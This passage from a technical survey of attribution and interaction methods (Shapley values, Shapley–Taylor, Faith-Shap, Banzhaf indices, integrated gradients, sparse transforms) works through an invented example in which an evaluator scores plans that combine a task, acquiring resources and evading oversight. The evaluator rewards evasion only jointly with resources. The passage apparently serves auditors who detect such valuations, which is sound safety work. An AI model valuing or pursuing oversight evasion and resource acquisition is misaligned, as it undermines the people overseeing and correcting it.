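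In the invented example, R and E are worth 6 together, so any division in the core must give them at least 6 of the 8 points. This leaves at most 2 for A, and A must also get at least 2, so A gets exactly 2. R must get at least 1 and E at least −1. The core therefore contains every division in which A gets 2, R gets anything from 1 to 7, and E gets 6 minus R's share.

The core allows any score for E from −1 to 5, so it doesn't determine whether evading oversight made the plan more attractive. The Shapley value, which gives 4 to R and 2 to E, is at the core's midpoint. The weighted scores of 5 and 1 are also in the core, and the two causal orders give its endpoints. The core determines the score of A, and it rules out the equal surplus division, which gives R and E only 4 points together.

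Some value tables have an empty core. In a three-member committee where two votes are enough to win, any two members can win without the third, so each pair's scores must add up to at least 1. Adding these requirements for all three pairs counts every member twice, so the three scores must total at least 1.5. But the full committee is worth only 1. This table is superadditive, so superadditivity does not guarantee that an acceptable division exists.

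If no pairwise interaction is negative in any context, the core is non-empty and contains the Shapley value. Under this condition, each concept adds at least as much when more concepts are already present. If concepts enter in some order and each is credited with the value it adds, the total credit of any group S is at least v(S), the value its members would have added without the other concepts. Every order therefore gives a division in the core. The Shapley value is the average of these divisions over all orders, so it is also in the core.

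### Gradients

If an evaluator accepts concepts in degrees, the gradient of its value estimate is another way to score them. Suppose a, r and e in the example's polynomial, v = 2a + r − e + 6re, can take any value between 0 and 1. The gradient lists how fast v changes as each variable increases: 2 for a, 1 + 6e for r and −1 + 6r for e. At the full plan, where all three variables are 1, the gradient is (2, 7, 5), the same as the removal contributions. At the empty plan, where all three are 0, it is (2, 1, −1), the same as the standalone contributions.

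Integrated gradients, a popular method for neural networks, averages each variable's gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the input and multiplies that average by the variable's change. Here all three variables go from 0 to 1 together. The gradient for r rises steadily from 1 to 7 and the gradient for e from −1 to 5, so their scores are 4 and 2, the same as their Shapley values.

The agreement depends on how the evaluator treats partly present concepts. If 6r²e replaces 6re, the value table stays the same, since r² equals r when r is 0 or 1. But the gradient for r at a point t along the line becomes 1 + 12t², and the gradient for e becomes −1 + 6t². Integrated gradients then gives R a score of 1 + 4 = 5 and E a score of −1 + 2 = 1. Two evaluators that assign the same value to every actual plan can therefore produce different concept scores, because their values can differ when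 concepts are only partly present.

### Shapley residuals

A model with interactions can have the same Shapley values as one without. In *Shapley Residuals*, Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues (2021) compare x₁ + x₂ + x₃ with x₁ + 2x₂x₃. If the inputs are independent and each has an average of 0, then when all three equal 1, both models output 3 and every Shapley value is 1. Like the invented example, the second model has one part that acts alone and two that act together.

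Shapley residuals measure what the scores lose in such cases. To compute the residual for R, one first records the change in value at every step that adds R to a plan, and records zero for every step that adds something else. If R had no interactions, some value table would have exactly these steps. In the example no table does, so the method finds the one whose steps have the smallest total squared error. This table's value for the full plan is the Shapley value of R, a result that the mathematicians Stern and Tettenhorst proved and that *Cooperative networks and Hodge-Shapley value* (2022) builds on. The remaining errors are the residual. For plans without the task, they are:

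| Step | Recorded change | Closest possible step | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add R to the empty plan | 1 | 2.5 | −1.5 |
| Add R to a plan with E | 7 | 5.5 | 1.5 |
| Add E to the empty plan | 0 | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| Add E to a plan with R | 0 | 1.5 | −1.5 |

The errors are the same in plans that contain the task. Each has magnitude 1.5, a quarter of the interaction between R and E. The residual for E has the same errors with opposite signs, and the residual for A is zero throughout. A set's residual is the sum of its members' residuals, so the residual for R and E together is also zero. An analyst can tell from this pattern that R and E interact only with each other.

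Kumar and colleagues found a change of sign like that of E in a model trained on real data. The model uses the light level and the hour to predict whether an office is occupied. In one case, fixing the light level at 320 raised the expected probability of occupancy by 0.16 when the hour was unknown, but lowered it by 0.24 when the hour was known to be 10. The Shapley value is the average of these two effects, −0.04, which suggests that light hardly mattered, but the large residual shows that it did.

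A residual warns about a score but doesn't provide a better one. Kumar and colleagues haven't tested whether residuals help people make better decisions. Computing a residual also requires the full value table, which limits the method to about 20 to 30 variables. *Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure* (2024) therefore describes exact residuals as too computationally demanding for language models and scores pairs of features instead.

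### What complete and linear scores cannot predict

A feature can have a positive Shapley value even when increasing it would lower the output, though people often read a positive score as a sign that increasing the feature would raise the output. Kumar and colleagues' 2020 paper gives the example f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The average output is 0 and the output at x = 1 is 2, so x gets a Shapley value of 2. But 2 is the highest output the model can produce, so any change in x lowers the output.

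*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this problem is general. Its theorem concerns methods that are complete and linear. Completeness, the paper's name for efficiency, means that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline. Linearity here means that if features don't interact, each gets the score it would get on its own. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

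In the theorem, a user sees only the scores and must decide between two hypotheses about how the output responds to small changes in one feature, for example whether it rises or falls. The user's decision rule has one guaranteed rate of correct answers when the first hypothesis is true and another when the second is true. If the class of possible models is rich enough, these two rates add up to at most 1, which the user could also achieve by ignoring the scores and tossing a coin.

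An example with a single feature shows why. Suppose the feature is the amount of resources in a plan, with a baseline of 0 and an actual amount of 1. Completeness requires a score of f(1) − f(0), where f is the evaluator's value estimate. One evaluator's estimate might rise steadily from 0 to 4 and keep rising beyond an amount of 1. Another's might rise from 0 to 5 at an amount of 0.8, then fall to 4 at an amount of 1 and keep falling. Resources score 4 in both cases, but slightly more resources would raise the first estimate and lower the second. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features, since the other features can each add a separate amount to the estimate.

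The theorem doesn't depend on interactions, but it does require features that can take more than a few values. It therefore doesn't apply directly to value tables, in which a concept is either present or absent. Interactions cause a similar problem there. The three evaluators below all value the full plan at 8 and have Shapley values of 2, 4 and 2 for A, R and E:

| Evaluator | Standalone contribution of E | Removal contribution of E |
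|---|---|---|
| 2a + r − e + 6re | −1 | 5 |
| 2a + 4r + 2e | 2 | 2 |
| 2a + 7r + 5e − 6re | 5 | −1 |

An auditor who knew only the Shapley values could not tell whether removing E would lower the plan's score by 5, lower it by 2 or raise it by 1.

A worst-case theorem does not show whether the models people actually train have the same problem. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular and three image datasets, with ten neural networks for each. They used each method's scores to predict whether raising a feature would increase the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all experiments. The plain gradient and other methods that examine only the input's neighbourhood sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method clearly beat chance on images.

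Their alternative is to decide on the question first and then run the model on enough changed inputs to answer it. This can take many evaluations. In their example with ten features, detecting whether a small change matters takes about 20,000 evaluations for a success rate above 90%. But for a concept E that is either present or absent, it takes only two evaluations, with and without E, to show what removing E would do to this plan.

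Later work has responded in part by giving up properties that the theorem assumes. *Prospector Heads* (2024) cites the result as a main reason for designing a method without completeness. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) also rejects completeness as too restrictive, but it keeps linearity and builds its scores from very simple functions whose explanation is uncontroversial. In *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), the scores only rank a model's components against one another. Adding the same number to every score doesn't change the ranking, so the sum of the scores has no meaning and completeness fails. Linearity also fails, because a component on its own has nothing to be ranked against and always gets zero. Avoiding the theorem's assumptions doesn't prove that a method's scores are informative, so each method still needs its own evidence that they are.

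*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reaches a separate negative result about ranking strongly correlated features. When several models fit the data about equally well but rely on different features, no ranking can be faithful to each model, stable across models and complete. This matters to developers who retrain an evaluator and expect the same concepts to rank highest.

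## Scoring combinations of concepts

In the invented example, Shapley values give resources (R) 4 points and evading oversight (E) 2 points, but these scores don't show that the two concepts have a joint effect of 6. An interaction index can show this because it scores combinations of concepts as well as single ones. The dividends score every combination, but a large plan has too many of them to report. Analysts therefore usually set a maximum order ℓ, the size of the largest combination they score. With ℓ = 2, they score only single concepts and pairs. Joint effects of three or more concepts then have no score of their own, and the indices differ mainly in how they distribute these effects among the remaining scores.

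### Why the Shapley axioms no longer fix one rule

The axioms behind the Shapley value have natural extensions to combinations, which Tsai and colleagues state as follows:

- Linearity: if a value table is a weighted sum of two others, each combination's score is the same weighted sum of its scores in those two.
- Symmetry: if two concepts add the same amount to every plan that contains neither, exchanging one for the other in a combination doesn't change its score.
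- Dummy: if a concept never changes the value of a plan, every combination that contains it gets zero.
- Efficiency: the scores of all combinations up to order ℓ add up to v(N) − v(∅).

With ℓ = 1, only the Shapley value satisfies all four axioms, but with ℓ = 2, infinitely many indices do. For example, a plan with concepts X, Y and Z might be worth 6 if all three are present and 0 otherwise. By symmetry, each single concept gets the same score a and each pair gets the same score b. Efficiency requires 3a + 3b = 6, so a + b = 2. This is the only constraint on a and b, because the dummy axiom doesn't apply when every concept matters, and linearity adds no constraint when the table has only one nonzero dividend.

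Linearity, symmetry and the dummy axiom do restrict the form of an index. The pairwise interaction extends to a set S of any size in a context T:

Δ_S(T) = Σ over L ⊆ S of (−1)^(|S|−|L|) v(T ∪ L)

For a single concept, Δ_S(T) is the amount it adds to T, and for a pair it is the interaction defined earlier. Grabisch and Roubens proved in 1999 that any index satisfying these three axioms is a weighted sum of Δ_S(T) over all contexts T outside S, with weights that depend only on the sizes of S and T. In *SHAP-IQ*, Fumagalli, Kolpaczki and colleagues (2023) say that how to choose a unique index from this family is an open research question, and they list three proposals, each with its own additional axiom.

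### The Shapley interaction index

Grabisch and Roubens added a recursive axiom, which derives the scores of larger combinations from those of smaller ones. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2020) put it into words for a pair in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*: the score of i and j is the Shapley value of i when j is always present, minus the Shapley value of i when j is always absent. The resulting rule is the Shapley interaction index:

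I(S) = Σ over T ⊆ N \ S of [|T|! (n − |S| − |T|)! / (n − |S| + 1)!] × Δ_S(T)

In terms of dividends, this is the sum of m(T) / (|T| − |S| + 1) over all sets T that contain S.

If Y is always present in the plan worth 6, then X and Z are worth 6 together and nothing separately, so X has a Shapley value of 3. If Y is always absent, X has a Shapley value of 0. The score for the pair X and Y is the difference between these values, which is 3. Each single concept keeps its ordinary Shapley value of 2.

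These scores add up to 3 × 2 + 3 × 3 = 15, more than the plan's value of 6. The index violates efficiency because the single scores already add up to the plan's whole value. The excess can grow with the number of concepts in the plan. Dhamdhere and colleagues calculate that if a plan is worth 1 and needs all n of its concepts, each pair scores 1/(n − 1) and the pairs alone add up to n/2. With twenty concepts, the pairs add up to ten times the plan's value.

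Fumagalli and colleagues describe a correction, the n-Shapley values, that restores efficiency. With ℓ = 2, each concept gives up half the score of every pair it belongs to, which leaves X with 2 − (3 + 3)/2 = −1. Dhamdhere and colleagues object to this kind of correction, because a concept that does good on its own can end up with a negative score. Their example is the model x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + c x₁x₂x₃, where each feature adds 1 by itself. The corrected single scores are 1 − c/6, which is negative when c is above 6. (The paper prints 1 − c/3, but with that number the scores don't add up to the model's output.)

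### The Shapley–Taylor index

Dhamdhere and colleagues keep efficiency and replace the recursive axiom with one they call interaction distribution. It applies to tables in which only one set T has a nonzero dividend. Any smaller combination inside T must get zero, unless its size is exactly ℓ. Joint effects of more than ℓ concepts thus go entirely to combinations of the maximum order. The scores are

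I(S) = m(S) if |S| < ℓ

I(S) = (ℓ/n) × Σ over T ⊆ N \ S of Δ_S(T) / C(n − 1, |T|) if |S| = ℓ

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. In terms of dividends, a combination of size ℓ gets m(T) / C(|T|, ℓ) from every set T that contains it, which is an equal share for each combination of that size inside T.

In the plan worth 6, the single concepts score 0 and the three pairs score 2 each. Like the Shapley value, the index can also be computed from random orders of entry. The score of X and Y is their average interaction in the context of the concepts that enter before both of them. Z comes first in a third of all orders. The interaction is 6 in those orders and 0 in the others, so the average is 2. In the Shapley interaction index, X and Y instead enter together as one player. Z comes before that player in half the orders, so the pair scores 3.

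### Faith-Shap

Tsai and colleagues start from another property of the Shapley value. If one tries to approximate a value table with an additive formula, and requires the formula to be exact for the empty and the full plan, the Shapley values are the amounts with the smallest weighted squared error. Faith-Shap extends this to a formula with terms for all combinations up to order ℓ. It chooses scores F that minimise

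Σ over S of μ(|S|) × [v(S) − Σ over T ⊆ S with |T| ≤ ℓ of F(T)]²

with weights μ(s) = (n − 1) / [C(n, s) × s × (n − s)] for the plans in between. Many other weights would also produce a best fit of some kind, but Tsai and colleagues prove that only these satisfy all four extended axioms. The solution is

F(S) = m(S) + (−1)^(ℓ−|S|) × [|S| / (ℓ + |S|)] × C(ℓ, |S|) × Σ over T ⊃ S with |T| > ℓ of [C(|T| − 1, ℓ) / C(|T| + ℓ − 1, ℓ + |S|)] × m(T)

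For the plan worth 6, one can find the scores without this formula. Efficiency requires b = 2 − a. The predicted value is then a for a plan with one concept and 2a + b = a + 2 for a plan with two, while the true value is 0 in both cases. There are three plans of each size, all with the same weight, so the best fit minimises a² + (a + 2)², which gives a = −1 and b = 3.

### Choosing among the three sets of scores

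The table shows the scores for this plan with ℓ = 2. The last three columns show the value predicted by adding up the scores of all single concepts and pairs in a plan.

| Index | Single concept | Pair | Sum of all scores | One concept | Two concepts | Three concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | 2 | 3 | 15 | 2 | 7 | 15 |
| Shapley–Taylor | 0 | 2 | 6 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Faith-Shap | −1 | 3 | 6 | −1 | 1 | 6 |
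| True value | | | | 0 | 0 | 6 |

The Shapley interaction index is useful for comparing X's Shapley value when Y is excluded with its value when Y is guaranteed. The pair score of 3 is the increase from the first to the second. It isn't meant to be added to the single scores.

Shapley–Taylor suits an analyst who wants to divide the 6 points and know what each concept does alone. It correctly gives each single concept a score of zero, since no concept here is worth anything by itself. Its pair scores divide an effect that requires all three concepts, so the prediction of 2 for a plan with only two of them is wrong.

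Faith-Shap suits someone who needs a short formula for predicting the value of plans in general. Its error on each of the six intermediate plans is 1 or −1, so its squared errors sum to 6, compared with 12 for Shapley–Taylor. But its scores are only meaningful together. An auditor who read X's score of −1 as a sign that the evaluator penalizes X would be mistaken, because X alone has a value of 0.

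Splitting each pair's score equally between its members gives X a total of 2 points under both Shapley–Taylor (0 + 1 + 1) and Faith-Shap (−1 + 1.5 + 1.5). This total is X's Shapley value. Any index that satisfies the four extended axioms also gives each concept a total equal to its Shapley value, because the totals after splitting satisfy the original axioms. Such indices differ only in how they divide a concept's Shapley value between the concept itself and its combinations.

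The differences also depend on ℓ. With ℓ = 3, Shapley–Taylor and Faith-Shap both give 6 to the triple and 0 to everything else. In the example with the task (A), resources (R) and evasion (E), they already match the dividends when ℓ = 2, because that example has no three-way interaction. Both give 2 to A, 1 to R, −1 to E and 6 to the pair R and E.

### Banzhaf indices

The Banzhaf interaction index is the unweighted average of Δ_S(T) over all contexts, so a set T that contains S contributes m(T) / 2^(|T|−|S|). In the plan worth 6, each single concept scores 1.5 and each pair 3. Tsai and colleagues also define Faith-Banzhaf, a best-fit version that gives every plan the same weight and doesn't require an exact fit anywhere. In the same example, its scores are −1.5 for each single concept and 3 for each pair, with a constant of 0.75. Its predictions are off by 0.75 for every plan.

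For single concepts, the Banzhaf value has a property that Gevaert and Saeys describe, called 2-efficiency. If two players merge into one, the new player's score is the sum of their old scores. If the analyst's vocabulary replaced X and Y with one concept that stands for both, that concept would get 3 points, the sum of their separate scores of 1.5 each. The Shapley value lacks this property, since the merged concept would again get 3 but X and Y separately have 2 each. An analyst who isn't sure how finely to divide a plan may therefore prefer the Banzhaf value, even though it lacks efficiency.

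### When indices disagree about the sign

All these indices average over contexts, and an average can hide a change of sign. In the three-member committee where two votes suffice, a pair's interaction is 1 without the third member and −1 with it. The Shapley interaction index weights the two contexts equally and gives every pair 0. Dhamdhere and colleagues consider this unreasonable, since no member can achieve anything alone. Their own index gives the context without the third member twice the weight of the other, so each pair gets 1/3. Faith-Shap, with ℓ = 2, gives 0 to each pair and 1/3 to each member. A pair score of zero may therefore mean that two concepts never interact, or that their interactions in different contexts cancel out.

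Tsai and colleagues have a larger example in which the indices disagree about whether people help or hinder one another. Eleven people can work on a task that needs at least two. Each contributes 1 unit, but each pair has a probability p of not cooperating, which costs an expected p units. For two or more people,

v(S) = |S| − p × |S| (|S| − 1) / 2

and for fewer, v(S) = 0. With p = 0.1, two people produce 1.9 units together and nothing apart, so their interaction in the empty context is 1.9. If one other person is already there, the first newcomer adds 1.9 and the next only 0.8, so the interaction is −1.1. In every larger context it is −0.1. The pair scores follow from the weight that each index gives to these three cases:

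| Index (ℓ = 2) | No others (1.9) | One other (−1.1) | Two or more (−0.1) | Score of a pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley–Taylor | 18.2% | 16.4% | 65.5% | 0.10 |
| Shapley interaction | 10.0% | 10.0% | 80.0% | 0.00 |
| Faith-Shap | 4.5% | 8.2% | 87.3% | −0.09 |
| Banzhaf interaction | 0.2% | 1.8% | 98.0% | −0.11 |

Tsai and colleagues argue that the intuitive scores are −0.1 for each pair and about 1 for each person. Faith-Shap comes close, giving each person 0.95. Its scores predict that a team of five produces 3.9 units, and the true value is 4. The Shapley–Taylor scores, which are 0 for each person and 0.1 for each pair, predict only 1. When p = 0.2, the full team produces nothing and every Shapley–Taylor score is zero, although a team of five would still produce 3 units.

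The example favours Faith-Shap because most possible teams are large. For a person working alone, Faith-Shap predicts 0.95, while Shapley–Taylor gives the correct value of 0. This error could matter in an audit if the important plan is one of the rare small ones.

The indices can also disagree in the opposite direction. In a second example by Tsai and colleagues, eleven family members can each build a wind turbine. The first turbine costs nothing, and then the cost per turbine falls as they build more. Two members who start from nothing are strong substitutes, because only one can have the free turbine. A pair scores −0.29 under Shapley–Taylor and −0.12 under the Shapley interaction index, but 0.07 under Faith-Shap and 0.09 under the Banzhaf index.

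### Integrated Hessians and Archipelago

Integrated Hessians (Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, 2021) extends integrated gradients to pairs. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli, 2026) classifies it as a serial method because it applies integrated gradients twice. The first pass gives each concept a score. The second treats that score as a model output and divides it among all the concepts.

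In the polynomial v = 2a + r − e + 6re, the first pass gives R a score of r + 3re and E a score of −e + 3re. The second pass divides R's 4 points into 2.5 for R itself and 1.5 for E, and E's 2 points into 0.5 for E itself and 1.5 for R. Only 3 of the 6 points from the joint term go to scores that connect R with E. The other 3 go to the concepts' own scores, so evading oversight appears to be worth 0.5 by itself when its standalone value is −1. Baniecki and colleagues show the same problem for the function x₁ + x₁x₂², where a ninth of the joint term goes to the individual effect of x₁ and four ninths to that of x₂.

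The method also needs second derivatives, which are zero almost everywhere in standard ReLU networks (those whose units compute max(0, z)). For example, the small network with the unit max(0, r + e − 1) has an interaction of 6 between R and E, but its second derivatives are zero everywhere except at the kink, where they don't exist.

Archipelago, which Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu introduced in 2020, scores groups of concepts instead of dividing interactions among three or more concepts into pairs. It measures each pair's interaction in two contexts, one with all other features at the baseline and one with all of them present, and averages the squares. Pairs with a high average count as interacting, and the method merges overlapping pairs into larger groups. Each group then gets the value it has alone, relative to the baseline. In the example with A, R and E, the groups are A with 2 points and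 R and E together with 6. In the plan that needs X, Y and Z, every pair interacts when the third concept is present, so all three form one group worth 6.

Archipelago squares the interactions, so those with opposite signs can't cancel, and it would detect the pairs in the two-vote committee. But it could miss an interaction that appears only in contexts between the two extremes. A group's score also combines its members' separate effects with their joint effects. The 6 points for R and E equal their dividend only because their separate values of 1 and −1 cancel.

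### Directional scores

A pair's score under the indices above is the same for both members. Baniecki and colleagues propose directional scores, which measure how much one concept changes the score of another. Their method, the Metagame, works with any rule φ that scores single concepts. To explain the score of concept i, it keeps i in the plan and treats the score itself as the value in a new game among the other concepts:

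ν_i(S) = the score φ_i in the plan that contains only i and the concepts in S

The influence of j on i is the Shapley value of j in this game. The individual effect of i is ν_i(∅), its score when it is the only concept in the plan. The individual effect and all the influences on i add up to i's original score, by the efficiency property of Shapley values.

Suppose φ is the Shapley value. In a plan that contains only E, E scores −1. Adding A leaves this score unchanged, and adding R raises it to 2. E's score of 2 is therefore the sum of an individual effect of −1, an influence of 0 from A and an influence of 3 from R. An auditor would know from these numbers that evading oversight is attractive only because of the resources.

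With Shapley values, however, the influence of j on i always equals the influence of i on j. R raises E's score by 3, and E raises R's by 3. Baniecki and colleagues prove that the two influences add up to the pair's Shapley–Taylor score for ℓ = 2, so each influence is half that score and the direction adds no information.

With gradient-based scores, two concepts can change each other's scores by different amounts. If the joint term is 6r²e instead of 6re, integrated gradients gives R 5 points and E 1 point. The individual effects are still 1 and −1, so E raises R's score by 4 and R raises E's by 2. This difference comes only from how the evaluator treats partly present concepts. It is not evidence that one concept causes the other or that the evaluator processes one first.

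### Three-way XOR

Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* that a single number per pair may be unable to express how concepts work together. They use a model with three binary inputs that outputs 1 if an odd number of inputs equal 1, and 0 otherwise (three-way XOR). The baseline replaces each missing input with a random bit and averages the output. If any input is missing, the average is 1/2, so knowing only one or two inputs doesn't help predict the output. The only nonzero dividends are the constant 1/2 for the empty set and the dividend of all three inputs together, which is 1/2 when the output is 1 and −1/2 when the output is 0.

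Their theorem divides indices into two groups. According to the theorem, Shapley–Taylor and Faith-Shap give every pair a score of zero and so erase the joint effect, while the Shapley interaction index gives each pair 1/4 or −1/4 and so presents an effect of three inputs as an effect of two. The claim about the first group is true only if the maximum order is at least three. These are the pair scores from the published formulas when the output is 1:

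| Index | Pair score, ℓ = 2 | Pair score, ℓ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Shapley–Taylor | 1/6 | 0 |
| Faith-Shap | 1/4 | 0 |

The zeros can't be right for ℓ = 2 because they violate efficiency. The scores must add up to 1/2, and Shapley–Taylor gives zero to single inputs, so the pairs must account for all of it. The proof by Aghilar and colleagues assumes that pair scores never depend on the dividends of larger sets, but they do when ℓ = 2.

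With ℓ = 3, the pair scores are zero and the triple has its own score of 1/2, so an analyst would miss the joint effect only by ignoring the triple's score. Aghilar and colleagues say that their theorem concerns this model and doesn't rule out pair scores in general. But the theorem shows that a table of pair scores, read alone, can make a strong joint effect look like no interaction or like three separate interactions.

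### Unique, redundant and synergistic parts

Aghilar and colleagues propose giving each feature three numbers instead of one. They measure how much a feature reduces the model's prediction error in every context and use the smallest reduction, the largest reduction and the reduction in the empty context:

- unique part: the smallest reduction
- redundant part: the empty-context reduction minus the smallest
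- synergistic part: the largest reduction minus the empty-context reduction

The three parts add up to the largest reduction. In three-way XOR with squared error, each input's unique and redundant parts are both 0, and its synergistic part is 1/2.

For a value table, one can replace the reduction in error with the gain in value. In the invented example, E's smallest gain and its gain in the empty plan are both −1, and its largest gain is 5:

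| Concept | Unique | Redundant | Synergistic | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: finishing the task | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| R: acquiring resources | 1 | 0 | 6 | 7 |
| E: evading oversight | −1 | 0 | 6 | 5 |

We can see from these numbers that evading oversight has a negative value by itself but a large positive effect when combined with certain other concepts, which we can't see from E's Shapley value of 2. We can't tell which other concepts are involved. The joint effect of 6 is also counted twice, so the scores don't divide the plan's value among the concepts.

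In the bus and taxi example, the bus adds 4 to the empty plan and 0 to a plan with the taxi, so its unique part is 0, its redundant part is 4 and its synergistic part is 0. But the split doesn't capture redundancy in a concept that adds nothing alone. In a three-member committee where two votes suffice, a member adds 0 when no other member agrees, 1 when one does and 0 when both do. The unique, redundant and synergistic parts are 0, 0 and 1, the same as in a committee that needs all three votes, even though the third vote is unnecessary when two suffice.

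A version for pairs can distinguish the two committees. Aghilar and colleagues define a pair's synergy as its largest positive interaction in any context, and its redundancy as the size of its largest negative one. If two votes are enough, each pair has a synergy of 1 and a redundancy of 1. If all three are needed, the synergy is still 1 but the redundancy is 0.

Replacing error with value also changes what the parts mean. When the XOR output is 0, learning the last input lowers the value from 1/2 to 0. This reduces the error, so the original split counts it as synergy. If the split uses gain in value instead, the same step has a unique part of −1/2, a redundant part of 1/2 and no synergy. A large redundant part in a value table can therefore mean either that concepts replace one another or that together they lower the value.

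Aghilar and colleagues applied the split to ten attention heads, components that move information between words, in the language model GPT-2. They measured how strongly the model preferred the correct one of two names when completing a sentence. They tested all 1,024 combinations of heads, replacing each absent head's activity with its average. One head lowered the preference by 0.24 when it was the only one of the ten present but raised it by 0.78 in the best combination, so its synergistic part was 1.02. Another head raised the preference by 0.15 on its own and lowered it by 1.21 in the worst combination. Its redundant part was 1.37 and its synergistic part was 0.04.

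## Measuring joint value in trained models

A plan with twenty concepts has 190 pairs of concepts but 1,048,576 subsets, and an exact interaction score can depend on all the subsets. If an evaluator takes a tenth of a second to score a plan, scoring every subset takes about 29 hours. With thirty concepts, it would take more than three years. Analysts therefore use far fewer evaluations, which requires assumptions about where the interactions are.

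### What cheap searches miss

The simplest searches start from the empty plan and add a few concepts at a time:

| Search with twenty concepts | Evaluations |
|---|---|
| Empty plan and single concepts | 21 |
| The same, plus every pair | 211 |
| The same, plus every triple | 1,351 |
| Every subset | 1,048,576 |

In the invented example, scanning single concepts shows only that evading oversight (E) has a score of −1. Scanning pairs as well shows that E has an interaction of 6 with resources (R). But scanning pairs misses the value of the earlier plan, which is worth 6 only when X, Y and Z are all present.

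It helps to scan again from the full plan, removing concepts one or two at a time. The full plan has a value of 6, and removing X, Y or both reduces it to 0, so the interaction between X and Y in the presence of Z is 6 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 6. For twenty concepts, this second scan takes another 211 evaluations.

Both scans miss the interactions in a five-member committee that needs three votes to pass a motion. One or two votes are too few, and removing one or two from five still leaves enough. Two members have an interaction of 1 if exactly one of the other three has already agreed, −1 if exactly two have, and 0 otherwise.

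### Sparse transforms

*SPEX* (2025) relies on sparsity, the assumption that only a few combinations matter. It describes the value table with Fourier coefficients instead of dividends. To get these, let s be 1 for a concept that is present and −1 for one that is absent. The invented table then becomes

v = 2.5 + s_A + 2s_R + s_E + 1.5 s_R s_E

where A is the assigned task. The constant is the average of all eight values, and the coefficient of each single concept is half its Banzhaf value. Three of the eight possible coefficients are zero. In a large table, nearly all of them might be, and an algorithm that can locate the others needs only a small fraction of the subsets. SPEX adapts such an algorithm from 2014, which failed in its original form on every problem in the paper. The paper leaves the theoretical analysis of the new version to later work.

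Fourier coefficients are used because noise affects them less than it affects dividends. Suppose each score has an independent error of typical size σ. The dividend of ten concepts adds and subtracts 1,024 scores, so its typical error is 32σ. A Fourier coefficient averages the same 1,024 scores with plus and minus signs, which reduces the error to σ/32.

However, sparsity depends on the description used. The plan that needs X, Y and Z has one nonzero dividend but eight nonzero Fourier coefficients, each equal to 0.75. A plan that needs ten concepts together has 1,024 nonzero Fourier coefficients.

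*ProxySPEX* (2025) adds the assumption that interactions among many concepts come with interactions among smaller subsets of those concepts. It fits decision trees to the scores of sampled subsets, then extracts the Fourier coefficients from the trees. The plan with X, Y and Z satisfies the assumption because the coefficients for all the smaller subsets are nonzero too. A rule that gives a point when exactly one or all three of three concepts are present doesn't satisfy it, because the only nonzero coefficients are the constant and the one for the triple.

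According to *ProxySPEX*, SPEX can handle about 1,000 features, while an earlier framework for computing interaction scores can handle only about 20. ProxySPEX needs about a tenth as many model runs as SPEX and reconstructs language model outputs 20% more faithfully than methods that score only single features. But a reconstruction that is accurate on average can still miss an interaction that matters in only a few subsets of features.

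Some evidence suggests that language models are sparse in this sense. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that typically found 50 to 150 interactions per input. In one of the paper's examples, the words "laws", "of" and "motion" together add 0.41 to a model's confidence score for the next word "acceleration". These interactions concern confidence in a word, so they don't establish that reward models or critics are sparse.

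Zhang and colleagues also give a reason to be careful with interactions among many words. They tracked interactions while fine-tuning several language models and checked which interactions also appeared, with the same sign, in a model with a different architecture. The interactions that remained after fine-tuning tended to involve few words and to generalise across models. Many of those that disappeared, or appeared late in training, involved more words, did not generalise, and largely cancelled one another out.

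### Exact scores and polynomial fits

*TT-FSI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) makes no assumption about the evaluator. Its method needs the complete value table first, but then calculates exact Faith-Shap scores faster. The weight that connects two sets in the Faith-Shap formula depends only on their sizes, so the algorithm can process one concept at a time and track two counts instead of comparing every pair of sets.

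Kim and Lee tested the method on tabular data with 8 to 20 features. Computing scores for combinations of up to three features took 7.95 seconds with 20 features. The results matched a direct calculation to about 14 decimal places where one was feasible. In a comparison with 14 features, methods that sample subsets had typical errors of 0.15 to 0.40 even with 10,000 samples, although the full table has only 16,384 entries. The exact method needs a value for every subset, which limits it to about 25 features. For a large critic, filling in the table would take much longer than computing the scores from it.

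Choosing a list of interactions in advance and fitting a polynomial to a sample of scores takes less computation. *PolySHAP* (Fumagalli, Witter and Musco, 2026) estimates Shapley values this way, splitting each combination's fitted coefficient equally among its members, as with dividends. With twenty concepts, the polynomial has 210 coefficients if it includes all pairs and 1,350 if it also includes all triples, and the method needs more evaluations than coefficients. The estimates are exact once the sample includes every subset, even if the chosen list leaves out real interactions.

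The tests covered 15 prediction tasks with 8 to 101 features and used at most 20,000 evaluations per explanation. Including pairs made the Shapley values more accurate, and including triples improved them further. The gains were smaller with 60 or more features, where the budget allowed only a few triples. These results are for the scores of single features, so they don't show how accurately the method estimates interactions.

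Analysts often evaluate each sampled subset of concepts together with its complement, the set of all the other concepts. Fumagalli and colleagues also explain why this common technique works so well. They prove that fitting an additive formula to such paired samples gives exactly the same Shapley values as fitting a polynomial with all pairs. The Fourier form suggests why. Taking the complement reverses the sign of every s but leaves products such as s_R s_E unchanged, so pair terms cancel from the difference between the two scores. Paired sampling can therefore estimate the Shapley values of R and E, 4 and 2, without distortion from their interaction, but the additive formula has no term that would reveal the interaction.

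### A reward fitted to museum visitors

Researchers have also looked for interactions in rewards. In inverse reinforcement learning, they infer a reward function that would explain observed behaviour. Rusu, Praturu and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, propose a reward that decreases as the squared distance between a state's features and a learned point increases. In Euclidean space, this squared distance is a sum with one term per feature, so the reward is additive. In hyperbolic space, which is curved, the distance depends on all the features jointly and the reward generally isn't additive.
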